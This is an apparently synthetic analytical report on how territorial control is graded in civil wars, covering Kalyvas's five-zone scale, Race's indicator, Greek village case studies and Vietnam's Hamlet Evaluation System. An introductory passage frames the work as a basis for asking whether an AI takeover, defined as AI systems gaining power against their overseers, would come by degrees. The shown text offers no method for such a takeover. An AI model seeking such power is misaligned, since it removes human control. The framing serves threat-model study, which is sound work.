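# Zones of Territorial Control in Civil Wars, and Whether AI Takeover Would Also Come by Degrees

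## What it means to control territory in a civil war

Territorial control in a civil war is the degree to which one side can operate in a place, make the people there comply and keep its rival out. Where two armies face each other across a front, a map in two colours shows control well enough, because each army holds the land behind its own line. Many civil wars have no such front. Government troops may patrol a village all day, and guerrillas may come in after dark to collect taxes and hold a meeting, then leave before morning. A map that assigns the village to one side leaves out the control the other has for part of the day. Armies and scholars have therefore tried to grade control instead of awarding each place to one side.

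### The two sides and the kind of war

Much of the vocabulary for describing territorial control in civil wars comes from political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Its opening chapter, *Concepts*, defines civil war as armed combat inside a recognised sovereign entity between parties who lived under a common authority when the fighting began. The definition does not depend on motives, and it covers most revolutions, anticolonial risings and wars of resistance against a foreign occupier. It excludes riots and ordinary crime, which do not seriously threaten anyone's sovereignty.

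Occupations fit the definition of civil war awkwardly, since a German garrison and the Soviet partisans around it had never answered to the same government. The case for including them is that occupiers rarely fight alone, so local people usually end up fighting each other too. More than a million Soviet citizens fought on the German side in the Second World War, according to figures Kalyvas collects in a later chapter, *A Theory of Irregular War I*, and the Algerians fighting for independence never outnumbered those fighting for France during the Algerian war of 1954–62.

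The incumbent is the side that holds the state during the war, or the occupying power and its local allies. The insurgent is its armed challenger. These neutral terms are useful because the combatants choose words that help their own side. Insurgents tend to prefer the name "civil war", which puts them on a level with the government, while incumbents prefer to call them bandits and terrorists. Kalyvas notes that in 1942 the German authorities in the occupied Soviet Union ordered their staff to replace "partisan" with "bandit", for what they called psychological reasons.

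Irregular war is war without clear front lines, in which at least one side hides among civilians. This hiding makes it hard to tell who controls an area. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. A patrol that meets no insurgents therefore learns little about who controls the area.

### Divided land and shared land

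Kalyvas first divides territory into zones of incumbent control, zones of insurgent control and contested zones between them. Under incumbent control, government troops and administrators move safely day and night. Under insurgent control, the insurgents keep government forces out day and night, and the state can neither collect taxes nor draft young men. One account he quotes, from the German-occupied Soviet Union, describes contested areas as "twilight zones" where a garrison held nominal control and partisans raided after dark, or where neither side had enough men to command steady obedience. Kalyvas later splits the contested category into zones 2, 3 and 4 of a five-zone scale: full incumbent control (zone 1), dominant incumbent control (2), parity (3), dominant insurgent control (4) and full insurgent control (5).

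The zones rest on a distinction between segmented and fragmented sovereignty. Sovereignty is segmented when each side fully rules separate places, and fragmented when both sides partly rule the same place. If a government holds the towns and rebels hold the mountains, the government has lost territory, but each place still has one ruler. In a village that one side rules by day and the other by night, people have to pay taxes to both sides and inform on neither.

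A sufficiently detailed map can show segmented sovereignty in two colours. Sovereignty that looks fragmented is sometimes segmented on a smaller scale, as when each village in a "mixed" district belongs wholly to one side. But Kalyvas observes that maps of irregular wars get messier as they get more detailed, and no map can divide a single street between two sides that use it at different hours. He cites the journalist Mark Danner on northern Morazán, in El Salvador, where villages belonged to the government, to the guerrillas, to both or to neither, and where army officers saw the towns in varying shades of pink and red.

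### What people want and what they do

Kalyvas argues that the word "support" covers two different things, a preference and an action, and that irregular war makes them diverge. He illustrates this with the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, as described by the American officer Stuart Herrington. A rice farmer there could be at an antigovernment rally at midnight, acting the outraged peasant while a Communist propaganda worker watched. The next morning he would send his children to the new government school and go to vote, watched by the government's hamlet chief. The village Vietcong (the Communist insurgents) would report that 90 percent of the villagers had actively supported the revolution, while the village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all of them for anti-Communists.

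Herrington offers these figures as examples of what each side reported to its superiors, not as survey results. Both could have been true, and if they were, at least 85 percent of the village appeared in both sides' reports. The farmer's conduct shows which side was watching him at midnight and which at nine in the morning, but very little about which side he hoped would win.

Evidence of private opinion is scarce. The Vichy authorities in France opened people's mail, and in December 1943 they counted 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic, which contradicted what observers had assumed about the French public. Even this evidence is unreliable, because anyone who suspected that a censor would read the letter had good reason to write a loyal one. A former Vietcong,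 asked whether he had joined willingly, said that support could not be called either voluntary or involuntary.

Kalyvas responds by setting motives aside and studying behaviour, above all collaboration and defection. He defines defection as a civilian's active collaboration with the rival side, for example by informing or by openly changing sides. A side needs only a few defectors. The Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a government-controlled hamlet, so a hamlet could look almost wholly obedient and still supply them with information.

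Kalyvas then makes a stronger claim, that as a war goes on, control leads to collaboration more than the reverse. In the sequence he describes, insurgents take a village, by force or because people there already like them, and collaboration with them rises. The army then drives them out by purely military means, and collaboration with the army rises, even if the villagers would rather have the insurgents back. If the army stays long enough, the villagers may come to prefer it. He quotes an opposing view from a historian of the Russian Civil War, that an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless those people had resented their previous rulers. Kalyvas grants that control and collaboration reinforce each other and that prewar loyalties help determine who holds what at the start, but he denies that loyalties continue to decide it.

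Several of Kalyvas's cases support his argument. In the Ille-et-Vilaine, in western France, the allegiance of villages in July 1795 followed the local military balance and the village's position more closely than the opinions its people had expressed in 1789–92. Many staunchly republican villages changed sides when counterrevolutionary rebels overran the countryside. A Taliban fighter who changed sides in 2001 said he had joined the Taliban because they were stronger and was leaving because the other side was now stronger. But the evidence is a collection of striking examples from dozens of wars, and Kalyvas himself calls it anecdotal.

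Compliance is part of what control means, so attempts to measure control can become circular. If a researcher rates a village as insurgent-held because its people feed the insurgents, the rating guarantees the finding that people in insurgent-held villages feed the insurgents. Testing that claim requires separate evidence of control, such as who can patrol a village or sleep there.

### Race's indicator

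Jeffrey Race, who was not a professional academic, gave the clearest statement of what such a measure should capture. *War Comes to Long An, the Classic We Hardly Know?* (Montesano 2011) recounts that Race served in Vietnam as a US Army officer from 1965 to 1967, splitting his time equally between headquarters and a district advisory team in the countryside. He left convinced that he and his fellow officers had often made decisions affecting people's lives without understanding the war. Within months he returned as a private researcher and interviewed people on both sides in Long An, a province south of Saigon. His book, *War Comes to Long An*, appeared in 1972.

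Kalyvas (2012), in *Empirics I*, the measurement chapter of his book in its online edition, takes his ideal indicator of control from Race. It is the probability that a certain event, or class of events, will not occur in a defined area within a defined period. Race's example is the probability that no hostile outsiders will move about a hamlet between six in the evening and six in the morning. In symbols:

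C(A, T, E) = the probability that no event of type E happens in area A during period T.

If control is measured as a probability, it can take any value from 0 to 1, so it is a matter of degree. A two-colour map rounds every value to 0 or 1, usually with no stated cutoff.

Under this definition, a rating also depends heavily on the period and area being rated. Suppose guerrillas enter a hamlet on one night in ten, at random. The government's control by Race's measure is then 0.9 for a single night, though it may be close to 1 during the day. For a month of thirty nights, it is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 0.04. For ten such hamlets together on one night, it is about 0.35 if the visits are independent. One officer could call the hamlet secure and another could call it penetrated, and both could be right if they had different periods in mind.

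Race's example also has a gap, because it counts only hostile outsiders. A hamlet whose own residents run the insurgent organisation might go for months without a suspicious stranger and earn a nearly perfect score for the government. One repair is to also estimate the probability that no government patrol will enter. Where the incumbent has full control, insurgents stay out and patrols come and go. In a village that one side rules by day and the other by night, each side can get in and neither can keep the other out for long. A remote hamlet that neither side bothers to visit will score high for both, though neither governs it.

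### Four choices

No one can observe Race's probability directly. Kalyvas suggests working from indicators such as each side's presence in and access to a place. This involves choosing a unit of space, a scale, the evidence, and a rule for adding up the units.

Researchers may rate control by hamlet, district or grid square. Large units take less work to rate, but they make it harder to distinguish segmented from fragmented sovereignty. A district with a garrisoned town and a ring of rebel villages will probably be rated as contested, although every place in it has one ruler. Policymakers who rely on that rating might treat the whole district as if its people were informing on each other to both sides.

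Any single scale from incumbent to insurgent control, whether it has two steps, five steps, or continuous values from 0 to 1, rests on the assumption that the insurgent gains whatever the incumbent loses. Kalyvas makes this assumption explicit in his formal model, where one side moves in when its rival abandons a territory. Such a scale has no place for the villages Danner describes, which belonged to neither side. Numbering the steps adds the risk that researchers will average the numbers, even though the change from zone 1 to zone 2 may not be the same size as the change from zone 2 to zone 3.

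Evidence about who controls an area usually comes from people with a stake in the answer. The two reports from Hiep Hoa show the problem with letting officials rate their own success. Researchers can instead use interviews conducted long after the war or records of attacks, but memories change, and a month without attacks can mean either that one side has won control or that neither side is trying to.

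A control share is a single figure for a whole country, made by combining the ratings of its parts, and it depends on how those parts are weighted. Kalyvas quotes a soldier's account of the insurgency in British-ruled Malaya, in which the government was secure in the towns and the insurgents in the jungle, with the villages, roads and plantations in between. Weighting those ratings by area gives the insurgents a large share of the country, but weighting them by population removes most of that share.

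### A date or a degree

A completion date is the day on which people say a conquest or takeover was finished. For South Vietnam, the usual date is 30 April 1975, when Saigon fell. But Race argued, as Montesano reports, that the war in Long An, a province near Saigon, had been decided by 1965, before American forces arrived there. If Race was right, the outcome in that province was decided a decade before the state fell.

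In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting power over human affairs against the will of the people meant to direct them. The question is whether a completion date or a graded measure, like those built for civil wars, would describe this better. This report starts with civil wars because graded measures already exist for them, and in several cases later events showed how reliable those measures were.

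## Greek villages, 1943–44: Kalyvas's five zones

Kalyvas built his five-zone scale to explain why armed men murdered civilians in one village and left a similar village nearby alone. He suspected that it depended on how firmly each side held the place. *Introduction* (Kalyvas 2012), the opening of his book's online edition, starts with two neighbouring villages in the Argolid, a region of the Peloponnese in southern Greece. The people of Manesi and Gerbesi were conservative, mostly of Albanian descent, and lived off small family farms of about the same size. They intermarried and shared many family names. During the German occupation, men from both villages joined the resistance, and both villages suffered German reprisals. Then, in August 1944, guerrillas massacred five families in Gerbesi, including old people and young children. Neighbours and even relatives of the victims helped to plan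 it. The same guerrillas went to Manesi looking for victims, but the villagers thwarted them.

To explain why the two villages fared so differently, Kalyvas looked at what the armed sides could do in each village and what its people dared to tell them. Land, religion and ethnicity cannot explain the difference, since the villages had all three in common. In the Argolid, the incumbents were the German occupiers and the Greek units fighting on their side, and the insurgents were the Communist-led resistance.

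### The coding rule

Kalyvas assigned each village to a zone by asking where each side kept its fighters and whether those fighters and their officials could move freely by day and by night. He also asked whether the weaker side had a secret organisation in the village and how often its fighters came in after dark.

| Zone | Permanent garrison | Free movement | Clandestine organisation | Night visits |
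|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full incumbent control | Incumbents, in the village or within an hour of it | Incumbent fighters and officials, day and night | Insurgents never set one up, or lost it completely | None: no insurgent activity reported |
| 2. Dominant incumbent control | Incumbents, in the village or within an hour of it | Incumbent fighters and officials, day and night | Insurgents have one in the village and hold secret meetings | Sporadic, by insurgent fighters |
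| 3. Parity | Incumbents, in the village | Incumbent fighters do not move freely at night, and officials usually sleep away from home | Insurgent organisers are active | Regular, by insurgent fighters |
| 4. Dominant insurgent control | Insurgents, in or near the village | Insurgent fighters and officials, day and night | Incumbents have one in the village and hold secret meetings | Sporadic, by incumbent fighters |
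| 5. Full insurgent control | Insurgents, in or near the village | Insurgent fighters and officials, day and night | Incumbents never set one up, or lost it completely | None: no incumbent activity reported |

(For zone 5 Kalyvas's printed rule reads "no insurgent activity reported". This is evidently a slip for incumbent activity, since the insurgents live there.)

Zones 1 and 2 look identical in daylight. Both have a garrison at hand, and soldiers and officials go where they like at any hour. Zone 2 differs only in having a secret cell and an occasional visitor after dark. A German officer could have inspected a zone 2 village many times and honestly reported it as fully under control. To apply the rule, a researcher needs evidence from people who belonged to the underground or knew who did, and most of those people are in the village.

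The column for night visits is a rough version of Race's indicator, the chance of a night without hostile outsiders. It uses "none", "sporadic" and "regular" in place of probabilities, which nobody recorded. Kalyvas's rule also fills the gap in Race's example, because a resident insurgent cell moves a village out of zone 1 even if no outsider ever comes.

Some villages fit no row of the table, such as those that neither side garrisons and those that insurgents hold by day and government troops raid every night. The rule counts a village as at parity only if the incumbent keeps a post there but loses control at night. That arrangement was familiar in occupied Greece, but in other wars control could be evenly balanced in other ways.

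### Why armed sides depend on informers

An armed side that wants to stop people from helping its rival has to punish those who help and spare those who don't. If soldiers shoot villagers at random, obedience protects nobody, and people may turn to the other side for protection. Selective violence requires information about individuals. Kalyvas sorts the sources of this information into physical traces such as captured documents, force (including torture), and what people tell willingly. He judges that willing informants are the most common source and probably the most effective, though he grants that hard evidence about torture is lacking. Paid informers are expensive and easy to spot in a contested countryside, which leaves denunciation, meaning casual tips from ordinary civilians.

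Selective killing therefore depends on both the armed group that carries it out and the neighbour who names the victim, often for private reasons. Kalyvas learned of a Greek mayor whom the rebels killed, probably after a malicious tip from the brother of a woman the mayor had falsely promised to marry. As mayor, he also had frequent dealings with the occupation authorities, which may have convinced the rebels to kill him.

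With tips like these, "selective" violence cannot mean accurate violence. Kalyvas cites the historian Peter Hart, who searched British police archives and found that very few of the people the IRA killed as informers in Ireland in 1916–23 had informed. British intelligence nonetheless rated the IRA's campaign against informers as highly effective. Kalyvas argues that deterrence only requires people to believe that the killers are choosing victims for what the victims did. People help the weaker side in secret, so a dead man's neighbours usually cannot tell whether he did. If they know that the killers have local agents and have seen no blatant mistakes, most will assume he did.

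Informing is dangerous in a small place because people can guess who did it. In one of the Greek villages that Kalyvas studied, the Germans brought a hooded man to the square to point out resistance members, and so many villagers recognised him that he had to take the hood off. Another villager explained why he had never reported the leftists who caused his uncle's death: "There were partisans roaming around the village". The partisans could deter him without being in charge, as long as he feared that the leftists' families could reach them.

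### Who defects

The formal model comes three chapters after *A Theory of Irregular War I* in Kalyvas's book. It begins with the civilian who is thinking of helping the other side. Let *i* be what he gains if nobody catches him and *u* what he loses if somebody does. Since *u* may mean prison, torture or death, it is larger than *i* for most people. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught, whether an official notices or a neighbour talks. Defection does not pay when

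p × u > (1 − p) × i

which is the same as p > i / (i + u). If capture costs three times what success brings, for example, people should stop defecting once the risk passes one in four.

Defectors face the greatest risk where the side they are betraying has full control, and none where the rival has full control. So the more control a side has over a village, the fewer people there defect from it. Under full control, Kalyvas writes, only martyrs defect, and under dominant control a few highly committed people do. At parity many people help both sides at once, as the farmer of Hiep Hoa did.

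### Who denounces

Next come two villagers, A and B. A is attached to one armed side and B to the other, and each decides whether to inform on the other. If A informs and his side kills B, A gains *x*, the satisfaction of getting rid of a local rival. But B's family may guess who was responsible and denounce A in return. Let *q* be the chance that they succeed, and *y* the cost to A, which is his life. The expected gain to A, once his side acts on the tip, is

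x − q × y

so he informs only if *q* is below *x*/*y*. For his simulation Kalyvas sets *x* at 33 and *y* at 100, which makes the cutoff 0.33. The chance that A's side acts on the tip at all makes the expected gain larger or smaller, but it cannot turn a gain into a loss. What B does makes no difference to the decision either. If B is informing on A, then A faces that danger whether he speaks or keeps quiet.

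Control affects *q*, the chance of retaliation, because B's family can retaliate only if they can reach the other armed side and that side can reach A. Suppose *q* is 0.1 where A's side dominates, 0.5 at parity and 0.9 where B's side dominates. A's expected gain from informing is then 23, −17 and −57 respectively, so he informs only where his own side can protect him.

The same calculation applies to B, so there are four possible outcomes. If A's side is much stronger, A informs and B keeps quiet. If B's side is much stronger, the reverse happens. If neither side can protect its supporters, both keep quiet, which Kalyvas compares to mutual deterrence between nuclear powers. Both would inform only if each side could protect its supporters in the same village, which he thinks is very unlikely because it would take two strong near-states in one place.

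The model's most striking result is that villagers keep quiet at parity, when the two sides are equally strong. This depends on an assumption, which Kalyvas states in a footnote, that the risk of retaliation at parity is high enough for *q* × *y* to exceed *x*. With his numbers, the risk must be above one in three, and the logic of the game does not guarantee that. If people hated their neighbours enough to put *x* at 60, a risk of 0.5 would no longer silence them, and both villagers would inform. We therefore need evidence from outside the simulation to know whether people really keep quiet at parity.

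### Where the killing should happen

The armed sides make the last decision, which is whether to kill. Killing removes defectors and frightens others out of defecting, but it can also drive people to the rival. Kalyvas assumes that a side kills when the benefit outweighs this loss of support.

In a village under full control, informers would be safe and would have reason to talk. But hardly anyone is defecting, so most of their tips would be false. The ruling side can also watch people directly through its own officials. It therefore has little reason to act on tips, and after it ignores a few, people stop bringing them. It may still imprison people or punish ordinary criminals.

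At parity, by contrast, defectors are everywhere and each side badly wants to be rid of them, but nobody will name them. Killing without names would risk driving the whole village to the enemy. There are both defectors to punish and people willing to name them only where one side has the upper hand but not full control.

| Zone | Defection the stronger side has to fear | Informers | Selective killing | Indiscriminate violence, if any |
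|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | Safe, but of no use | None | By insurgents |
| 2 | Some | Talk to the incumbents | By incumbents | By insurgents, less likely than in zone 1 |
| 3 | Much, towards both sides | Silent | None | Unlikely |
| 4 | Some | Talk to the insurgents | By insurgents | By incumbents, less likely than in zone 5 |
| 5 | Almost none | Safe, but of no use | None | By incumbents |

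The last column follows from the same reasoning about information. A side that has lost a village has no informers left there, so any attack it makes is indiscriminate, by bombing the village or burning houses.

Kalyvas turns these predictions into testable hypotheses, which he numbers 2 to 5:

- Hypothesis 2: the more control a side has, the less likely it is to use violence of either kind. Incumbents should not kill in zone 1, nor insurgents in zone 5.
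- Hypothesis 3: the less control a side has, the less likely it is to kill selectively, and the more likely it is that any violence it does use will be indiscriminate. This covers insurgents in zones 1 and 2 and incumbents in zones 4 and 5.
- Hypothesis 4: where the two sides share control unequally, the stronger one does most of the killing, which means incumbents in zone 2 and insurgents in zone 4.
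- Hypothesis 5: at parity, in zone 3, neither side is likely to kill selectively.

The general wording of Hypothesis 2 is too broad. Incumbents have more control in zone 2 than in zone 3, but Kalyvas expects them to kill selectively in zone 2 and to refrain from killing in zone 3. The hypothesis fits his model only at the two ends of the scale.

Hypothesis 5 sets Kalyvas's theory apart because it predicts that villages in zone 3, where control is evenly split, will be "oases of peace". Several rival theories predict the worst violence there. Kalyvas reads the political theorist Hannah Arendt as implying this, because power is in jeopardy where the contest is closest. The same prediction follows from the idea of a security dilemma, in which each side strikes first because it cannot tell the other's defensive moves from preparations to attack, and from the view that people take revenge wherever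 authority has broken down. If Kalyvas had found most of the killing in zone 3, his theory would have failed and the evidence would have supported these rivals.

The theory also gives a reason for having five zones. A scale with a single contested category would combine villages at parity, where Kalyvas expects no selective killing, with villages under dominant control, where he expects nearly all of it, and the average would describe neither group. Researchers also can't infer a village's zone from its death count alone, because a village with few deaths could be in zone 1, 3 or 5.

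Kalyvas extends the argument to whole wars. Wars in which villages keep changing hands should be among the deadliest, because villages then spend much of their time under dominant but incomplete control. A long stalemate in which few villages change hands could be safer for civilians. Two wars of equal length, with the same share of land "contested", could therefore differ greatly in how many civilians die.

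### The Argolid villages

Kalyvas tested the theory in two of the Argolid's three counties, Argos and Nafplia. In *Coding Protocols*, an appendix to the book, Kalyvas (2012) counts 61 villages and explains how he chose them. He included nearly all the communes, the smallest units of local government, but left out two in the far east because they had closer ties to the third county. He generally counted hamlets inside a commune separately if more than 200 people lived there. He also counted one smaller hamlet because it was remote and ran its own politics, and he merged four hamlets with slightly more than 200 people into the villages they belonged to.

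Kalyvas treated the larger and more independent hamlets as separate units, which reduced the risk of rating a commune as contested when each settlement in it had one ruler. He studied nearly every settlement in the two counties, so he could not pick only villages with memorable massacres. Quiet villages are as necessary to the test as violent ones because he predicted no selective killing in three of the five zones.

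He reconstructed the course of the war in each village from interviews, court archives and secondary works, and rated control in successive periods. A village could therefore change zones during the war, and he could count its killings under the zone it was in when they happened. The region was also ethnically and religiously uniform, so hostility between ethnic groups could not account for differences between villages.

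Kalyvas (2012) reports the test in the chapter *Empirics II* and describes the results as "broadly supportive" of the theory. He also found that insurgent control predicted insurgent killing better than political factors did, which bears on the alternative explanation that the partisans killed people in villages whose politics they disliked. To check whether the Argolid was typical, he compared it with other villages from across Greece.

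The theory failed in two ways. In some villages it predicted killings that did not happen. Kalyvas suggests that people who had got through an earlier moment of danger without bloodshed felt obliged to treat each other well, and kept holding back even when they would have gained from informing. In other villages people killed when the theory predicted they would not, and he points to revenge as the reason. He adds that most revenge took place when the chance of retaliation was low. This supports part of the model, since even people seeking revenge seem to have taken *q* into account.

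Both explanations are plausible, but Kalyvas offered them to account for failures he had already seen, so the same villages cannot also confirm them. Both also involve people acting on what happened earlier in the war, whether returning a kindness or avenging a brother, while villagers in the model consider only who is strong today.

The massacre at Gerbesi poses a different problem for the theory. Local people helped the guerrillas plan it, which fits the account of joint production. But the guerrillas killed young children, who cannot have died for anything they had done, so the massacre is hard to classify as either selective or indiscriminate. Manesi, a neighbouring village that the same guerrillas could enter, was probably in the same zone that August. If so, control does not explain why Manesi escaped. Its people refused to cooperate. A measure of control can show where such a refusal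 was likely to matter, but it does not predict which villages would refuse.

### Almopia

Kalyvas studied a second region, Almopia in northern Greece, to find out whether ethnic division makes a civil war more violent. Almopia resembled the Argolid in many respects, but its people belonged to different ethnic groups with real animosity between them. He carried out interviews and archival research there in 2000 and 2001, according to *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his account of the project for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, which funded it.

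Violence was considerably less widespread in Almopia than in the Argolid. Ethnic division seemed to have little effect of its own, and any effect Kalyvas could isolate reduced violence by deterring people where control was contested. He attributes most of the difference between the regions to how the two sides fought: their resources, how militarised the conflict was, and the incumbents' ability to move people out of the mountains and close to well-defended towns.

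The resettlement fits the five-zone theory well, because moving people from contested hills to the edge of a garrison town puts them under nearly full incumbent control, where selective killing should be rare. But the two regions also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of resettlement. Kalyvas warned that the results did not generalise to all conflicts. Almopia is evidence against the claim that ethnic hatred by itself produces mass killing. It is weaker evidence for the prediction that killing peaks in zones 2 and 4, because a region can have little killing for reasons unrelated to the zones.

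### Did the killings shape the ratings?

A researcher who reconstructs control decades later might infer it from the killings. If a witness remembers a village as "under the partisans" chiefly because the partisans shot three people there, the researcher would put it in zone 4. A village where the occupiers' allies did the shooting would go into zone 2, and a village with both sides present and no deaths would look like parity. Repeated across the region, this mistake would make the data fit Hypotheses 4 and 5 perfectly, even if control had nothing to do with killing.

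Kalyvas's coding rule answers part of this objection because it is based on garrisons, movement, secret organisations and night visits, not on deaths. He also found that control in the Argolid depended largely on geography. The hills and the distances between places predate the killings, so to that extent the killings cannot have produced the pattern of control. The location of a German garrison also tends to leave traces in archives, whatever witnesses remember.

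Still, the rule does not entirely exclude violence. A village belongs in zone 1 only if there are no reports of insurgent activity. If an insurgent raid counts as activity, zone 1 cannot contain insurgent violence, so part of the test is true by definition, and the indiscriminate insurgent violence that Hypothesis 3 allows there can never be observed. The rule works better if "activity" refers only to organising. The requirement that the enemy's underground be absent or "completely destroyed" has a similar problem, because armed men often destroy an underground by killing its members.

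Timing makes this worse, because in Kalyvas's theory selective killing increases the killers' control in the next period. Suppose a village starts the month in zone 2. The incumbents kill four members of the insurgent cell, the rest flee, and the village ends the month in zone 1. A researcher who rates the village as it was at the start will record four killings in zone 2, as the theory predicts, but one who rates it as it was at the end will record them in zone 1, where the theory predicts no killings by incumbents. Rating villages by period helps only if the rating describes the village before the killings began.

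The objection weakens some of the findings more than others. Witnesses are unlikely to forget whether a garrison lived in their village, so the distinction between German-held and partisan-held villages is probably reliable. The distinction between dominant incumbent control and parity is less reliable, because it depends largely on whether partisans came in sporadically or regularly at night, which witnesses were recalling about half a century later. Hypothesis 5, the boldest of the four, depends on this second distinction.

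Ratings that someone else made during the war for another purpose would avoid much of this. In *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), a review of research that followed his book, Kalyvas reports that the US military's hamlet ratings from Vietnam gave results consistent with the model. He also calls measuring control difficult and laborious, and describes the Greek civil war as a limited setting for the test.

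### Villagers who look ahead

Kalyvas concedes that his model is static. Villagers in the model inform if the risk of retaliation is low enough, which they judge by who is strong now, not by who will be strong later. The model also takes troop movements as given and assumes only two armed sides. Kalyvas defends the assumption of two sides by arguing that even in a war with many factions, usually only two are fighting in any one locality.

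Kalyvas defends the assumption that people think only about the near future with evidence from Greece. A British official who toured Western Macedonia in 1948 thought peasants there were living from day to day. A BBC correspondent whom the rebels had kidnapped said people could look only a few weeks ahead. In 1944 a Greek observer wrote that the collapse of communications had left people with no idea what was happening in the next district. People who know so little about the wider war may well treat the local balance as permanent.

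But a few weeks can be long enough for a village to change hands. An informer whose side dominates the village might face a 0.1 risk of retaliation if his side stays and a 0.8 risk if it leaves. If he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will leave, his overall risk is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.38. The model predicts that he will inform, but 0.38 is above Kalyvas's cutoff of 0.33, so he keeps quiet, even if the garrison, patrols and night visits are the same as the week before.

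One of Kalyvas's witnesses, a Communist villager, reasoned this way. After a guerrilla put a local man before a "popular court" and beat him up, the villager protested that his neighbours would suffer for it. "You are leaving but we have to stay here," he told the guerrilla. He supported the guerrillas, and they were strong enough that day to hold a trial in the open, but he was already worried about who would arrive once they left.

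The zones show the level of control in a village but not how it is changing. A village is coded 2 whether the incumbents have just driven the partisans into the hills or are about to leave. Later research suggests that the direction matters. In his 2012 review, Kalyvas discusses Jennifer Ziemke's work on Angola, where abuse of civilians tended to rise as an armed group lost control, probably because a retreating side uses terror to stop people from deserting it all at once. He also lists assumptions that later work might relax, including that armed sides learn whom to target mainly from local civilians. By then, studies of a Colombian city and of the West Bank and Gaza had found selective killing where his model predicted little.

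## South Vietnam, 1967–75: rating every hamlet

American officers graded control in South Vietnam during the war, whereas Kalyvas had to reconstruct it in Greece from memories half a century later. The Hamlet Evaluation System ran from January 1967 to January 1974 and was meant to cover every hamlet in the country each month. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) keeps the files, and its *List of Scanned Documentation* reproduces many of the original forms and instructions.

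South Vietnamese officials had been trying to measure security since at least 1963, and from 1964 they reported jointly with the Americans. Those reports dealt mostly with military security. The US Secretary of Defense asked his analysts to design a better system. Their analyses of the new ratings went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary and the President.

### Eighteen indicators and a letter

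The senior American adviser in each district rated its hamlets. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) describes these advisers as army officers, majors or above, who lived in the district with a small American staff. The median district covered 377 square kilometres and had 36 hamlets in 1969. Seeing every hamlet once a month would have meant visiting more than one a day in a war zone, so an adviser must often have relied on what others told him.

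In the original version, he graded each hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, including the local guerrilla unit, insurgent forces from outside, the hamlet's defences, and the insurgents' secret political organisation, which the Americans called the "infrastructure". The other nine concerned development and government, such as schools, clinics, public works and how officials responded to what people wanted. An A was worth 5 points and an E was worth 1, and the total determined the hamlet's overall letter grade.

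| Grade | Total score | Insurgents | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81–90 | Driven out, with no sign of a secret organisation | Elected hamlet government; all officials live there |
| B | 63–80 | Capable only of desperate raids; most leaders gone | Officials live there; defence force partly effective |
| C | 45–62 | Sniping and mining on the roads to the hamlet | Officials usually present at night |
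| D | 27–44 | Active in the hamlet at night; some taxation and terrorism | Some residents take part in running the hamlet |
| E | 18–26 | Effective attacks; secret organisation intact | Ineffective officials, usually there only by day |
| VC | None | In control, and operating openly | Officials enter only on military operations |

The instructions classed A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure, and D and E hamlets as contested. This meaning of "contested" is narrower than Kalyvas's zones 2 to 4, because insurgents could still harass a C hamlet and part of their organisation could survive there, which would keep it out of his zone 1. The contested category also included abandoned hamlets.

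NARA's documents include an example of one hamlet's answers. On the nine security indicators it received three As, four Bs and two Cs, and on the nine development indicators two Cs, four Ds and three Es. The scores work out as follows:

- Security: (3 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (2 × 3) = 37
- Development: (2 × 3) + (4 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 17
- Total: 54, an average of 3.0, which is a C

On security alone this hamlet averages 4.1, a B, and on development alone it averages 1.9, a D. If the two sets of answers were swapped, the hamlet would have good schools and public works but a serious guerrilla problem, and its total would still be 54, the same C. An analyst could tell these hamlets apart because the files stored the security and development answers separately, but a general looking at a map of letter grades could not.

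Hamlets under Viet Cong control received no score, which could distort averages. If a district has three hamlets scoring 60, 50 and 20, its average is about 43. If the Viet Cong then take full control of the third hamlet, it drops out and the district's average rises to 55.

### The 1970 revision

The Simulmatics Corporation, a Defense Department contractor, checked the advisers' ratings from April 1967 against the opinions of hamlet residents and chiefs and the observations of its own team. It found that advisers did not all use the same standard, so a difference between two districts' ratings might reflect how the advisers graded rather than conditions in the hamlets.

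The revised system, which the Americans called HES70, separated reporting from grading. Advisers answered factual multiple-choice questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer applied the same scoring rules everywhere. NARA's file descriptions count 82 questions about the hamlet and 86 about its village. One monthly question was whether armed enemy forces had been in the inhabited part of the hamlet, with the answers "no", "once", "sporadically" and "regularly". Another question dealt with the insurgents' secret organisation and offered five answers:

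1. None known or suspected.
2. Sporadic covert activity, with little or none in the open.
3. Regular covert activity, and sporadic open activity, generally at night.
4. The main authority at night, but mostly covert by day.
5. The main authority day and night.

These answers come close to Kalyvas's coding rule, and they depend less on the adviser's judgement than an A-to-E grade for the infrastructure does.

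The computer combined the answers using Bayesian analysis, which starts with a probability for each possible grade and adjusts it with each new piece of evidence. The table shows how this works for two answers, using invented percentages. The real system scored 19 aspects of pacification and then combined the scores.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any answers | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
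| How often hamlets of this grade report armed insurgents "once" | 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| How often they report sporadic covert activity | 10% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability after both answers | 2% | 26% | 52% | 16% | 3% |

Each figure in the last row is the product of the three above it, scaled so that the row adds up to 100%. The hamlet is most likely a C. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, its average score is about 3.07, which rounds to 3. Decades later, researchers found the rounding useful.

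In January 1971 the analysts changed the scoring again to give more weight to political factors such as terrorism and the insurgents' secret organisation. American advisers left in 1972, and Vietnamese officials took over the reporting. A chart of grades from 1967 to 1974 spans two changes in scoring and one change of raters, so some of the movement it shows may not reflect changes in the hamlets themselves.

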